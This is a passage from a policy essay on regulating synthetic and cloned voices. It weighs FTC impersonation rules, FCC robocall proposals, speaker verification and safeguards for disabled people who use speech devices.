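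A rule based on deception still requires someone to decide what is misleading. Enarsson, in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online*, finds that EU rules rarely define disinformation precisely, though they treat it as especially serious around elections, political advertising and crises. The Digital Services Act tries to avoid censorship by requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks. This protects lawful speech from direct orders but leaves private companies to define disinformation, and a company that fears regulators may label too much content as misleading.

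FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that people watch many deepfakes with the same "willing suspension of disbelief" they bring to film effects, according to CyberScoop. He asks whether viewers expected something authentic and whether the maker misrepresented it or left out something important, so he expects the FTC to judge cases individually. This approach would treat Varley fairly, because people who listen to a councillor expect the councillor's own views and get them. But individual judgments are slow, so they offer little to a broadcaster who needs an answer before the evening news.

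#### Verification of the accountable speaker

Listeners often want to know whether a message really comes from the person named, and a notice that the audio is synthetic cannot settle that. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building AI Trust at Scale* describes a framework that does address it, developed by the Creator Assertions Working Group, a standards body. The framework builds on C2PA records and lets people attach the "who" and "why". Varley's council could sign its recordings, and listeners could then check that a clip came from the council, even if it used a cloned voice, without learning anything about his health.

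Some verification systems check for a human voice instead. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the telephone proposal discussed earlier, describes a technique from a company called OriginStory. It verifies at the moment of recording that a person produced the speech, then embeds that fact in the audio as a watermark or signature. This would help a grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice. But a phone network that accepted only authenticated human speech would also treat speech from every voice prosthesis as fraudulent.

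American telephone rules already require accountability, because callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice must identify themselves at the start of the call. The FCC proposed exempting disabled callers from both this rule and the consent requirement. Waiving consent is easy to defend, but the identification waiver is more doubtful, since most people say who they are when they call a stranger, and someone with a speech device can store the sentence and play it with one tap. Requiring identification also means that a caller who gives a false name has told a lie the victim can later prove.

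A verified speaker can still lie, and a person who signs a Korean dub without knowing Korean accepts responsibility for a translation they cannot check. The more serious problem is the risk to people who need anonymity. WITNESS criticises the Indian provision on revealing users' identities because a complainant could exploit it to unmask journalists or human rights defenders, and wants a court to authorise any such disclosure. Verification should therefore be voluntary. Even then, once signed recordings are common, listeners may start to distrust unsigned ones, much as some viewers in the label experiments became more trusting of unlabelled posts, so a tenant's lack of a digital credential should not be treated as a sign of forgery.

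#### Penalties for impersonation, whatever the tool

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in effect since 1 April 2024, makes it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body or its officers (CustomsMobile, *Impersonation of government prohibited*). A parallel provision covers businesses. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists examples that don't require AI, such as a government seal on a vehicle or a website at "rnicrosoft.com", where an "r" and an "n" imitate an "m".

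The rule's drafting history shows how a ban on impersonation can exclude harmless conduct. One group complained that the draft would apparently forbid dressing up as an FTC commissioner for a Halloween party. The FTC added the words "materially" and "in or affecting commerce", which exclude costumes, parody and political or other non-commercial speech that has no bearing on a transaction. The FTC need not prove intent to establish a violation, but to obtain civil penalties it must show that the offender knew the conduct was unlawful or that the circumstances implied that knowledge. Materiality is close to the reliance condition in the definition of deception used here, because a false pose is material only if it could affect people's decisions.

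Under this rule, Varley, an authorised dub and the tenant's letter need no label, exemption or explanation. The rule would apply to a fraudster who imitated an American official's voice to sell bogus permits, whether with a voice generator or by mimicry. It does not cover someone who uses a stolen voice for a purely political hoax, which would need another law.

The rule still has large gaps, though. It does not cover a voice clone of a private person, such as a grandson in trouble. In 2024 the FTC proposed to add individuals, and *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, records a hearing on 17 January 2025. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* lists the rule among its current rulemakings for 2026, and in September 2026 the rule's title still named only government and businesses. The FTC considers such impersonation already unlawful under its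 general ban on deceptive practices. The rule adds a quicker way to recover victims' money, which became important after the Supreme Court closed another route in 2021.

The FTC also considered making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that impersonators would use their goods or services. Many commenters feared that this would punish innocent companies, and in December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with it for the time being (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of voice-cloning tools therefore face no specific liability under the rule. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked whether to update the rule to address platforms' part in promoting these scams. McDermott (2026) explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* that the concern is advertising systems that help scams reach consumers. That concern does not depend on how the advertisement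 was made.

Penalties also come late. The FTC has secured more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect and removed 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). The $80 million is about 2% of what Americans reported losing to imposter scams in 2025 alone. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that many call-centre scammers are overseas and do not fear civil enforcement, CyberScoop reports. An origin-based rule would not reach them either, since they can use tools that add no mark.

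Prevention can also focus on conduct. The FCC's notice describes a Google test of software that runs on the phone, listens for language and conversation patterns typical of scams, and warns the user during the call. Such software should flag a thief who demands gift cards in a natural voice, but not a person who uses a speech device to ask about a second-hand wheelchair. A detector of synthetic speech would miss the thief and flag the person using the device. The scam-detection software would still need testing with people who use speech devices, because their long pauses and stored phrases might look suspicious to a system trained on ordinary calls.

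### Fraud through a disability exemption

The FCC asked whether scammers could use its proposed exemption to defraud people and, if so, how it should change the proposal. The answer depends on what the exemption allows. If it only removes a duty to announce a synthetic voice, scammers gain little, because they can ignore the duty anyway. If phone networks block synthetic voices but let registered disabled callers through, criminals will try to buy, steal or fake registrations. A legal exemption alone is therefore safer than a list of approved callers.

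Several safeguards work without medical evidence:

- **A live caller.** The FCC assumed that exempt callers would be "present and communicating" during the call. A phone company could limit each exempt user to one conversation at a time, which no honest caller would notice and which would cripple a campaign that makes hundreds of calls at once. Users would not have to count their calls.
- **A name.** Keeping a simple duty to say who is calling preserves a clear lie to prosecute.
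- **No mass advertising.** The FCC would bar all advertising and telemarketing from exempt calls. Barring only recorded or automated sales messages would stop most abuse and still let an estate agent with a speech device ring a homeowner.
- **Permission from the voice's owner.** A cloning service could check that the person agreed. Asking them to read a sentence aloud would exclude people who have already lost their speech, as Jennifer Wexton had, so the service would need an alternative, such as a video call in which they type their answers.
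- **Loss of the exemption.** Anyone who uses it to deceive should face liability as though it had never applied.

In the example of 1,000 clips, checks like these are meant to keep the number of fakes that claim the exemption near three rather than 20. None would stop a patient criminal who phones one victim at a time under a stolen name. Requiring proof of disability would not reliably stop that person either, since anyone who steals identities can probably forge a doctor's letter, and it would burden everyone who claims the exemption honestly.

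### Safeguards for any design

Every design makes mistakes and collects some information, so the same protections are worth having whichever rule a legislator chooses.

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more than the task requires. WITNESS argues that where a record must include information about a user, the system should hold as little as possible, and the people with rights over that information should control it. India's permanent identifiers lack this protection, and WITNESS warns that a government could compel companies to link them to individual accounts. For software that analyses calls, the FCC asked whether it should restrict recording, keeping transcripts, sharing content and using the analysis for anything except a warning. These limits would help AAC users, whose calls may be about health more often than other people's.

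Notice means telling people when a system has labelled, blocked or removed their content, and why. WITNESS points to the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that human rights organisations drew up and major platforms endorsed. The principles call for notice before action or promptly after it, a meaningful appeal and public reporting. India gives platforms three hours to act on a takedown order, or two for intimate images, but requires none of these. WITNESS accepts that speed matters more than usual for intimate images, because each view adds to the harm. For most other content, it wants notice and a chance to object before removal, with faster appeals where the subject is urgent.

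Publishing error rates by group would show whether the mistakes fall evenly. In the imagined example, a reviewer wrongly flags 28 of 930 honest clips, a low error rate of about 3%. But if only ten of the 930 clips come from people who use voice aids, and six of those ten are among the 28, the overall rate hides a 60% error rate for that group. Platforms could measure this without asking users about their health by inviting volunteers who use speech devices to submit test clips.

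An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. Adelphi did not give Orion Newby that. The appeal should also accept evidence that fits the person's circumstances. Varley could supply his typed text, a dubbing company the original recording and the translator's notes, and a tenant the Polish draft. The people appealing also have to be able to use the process. A telephone line that disconnects after ten seconds of silence would shut out a caller who is still typing the first sentence.
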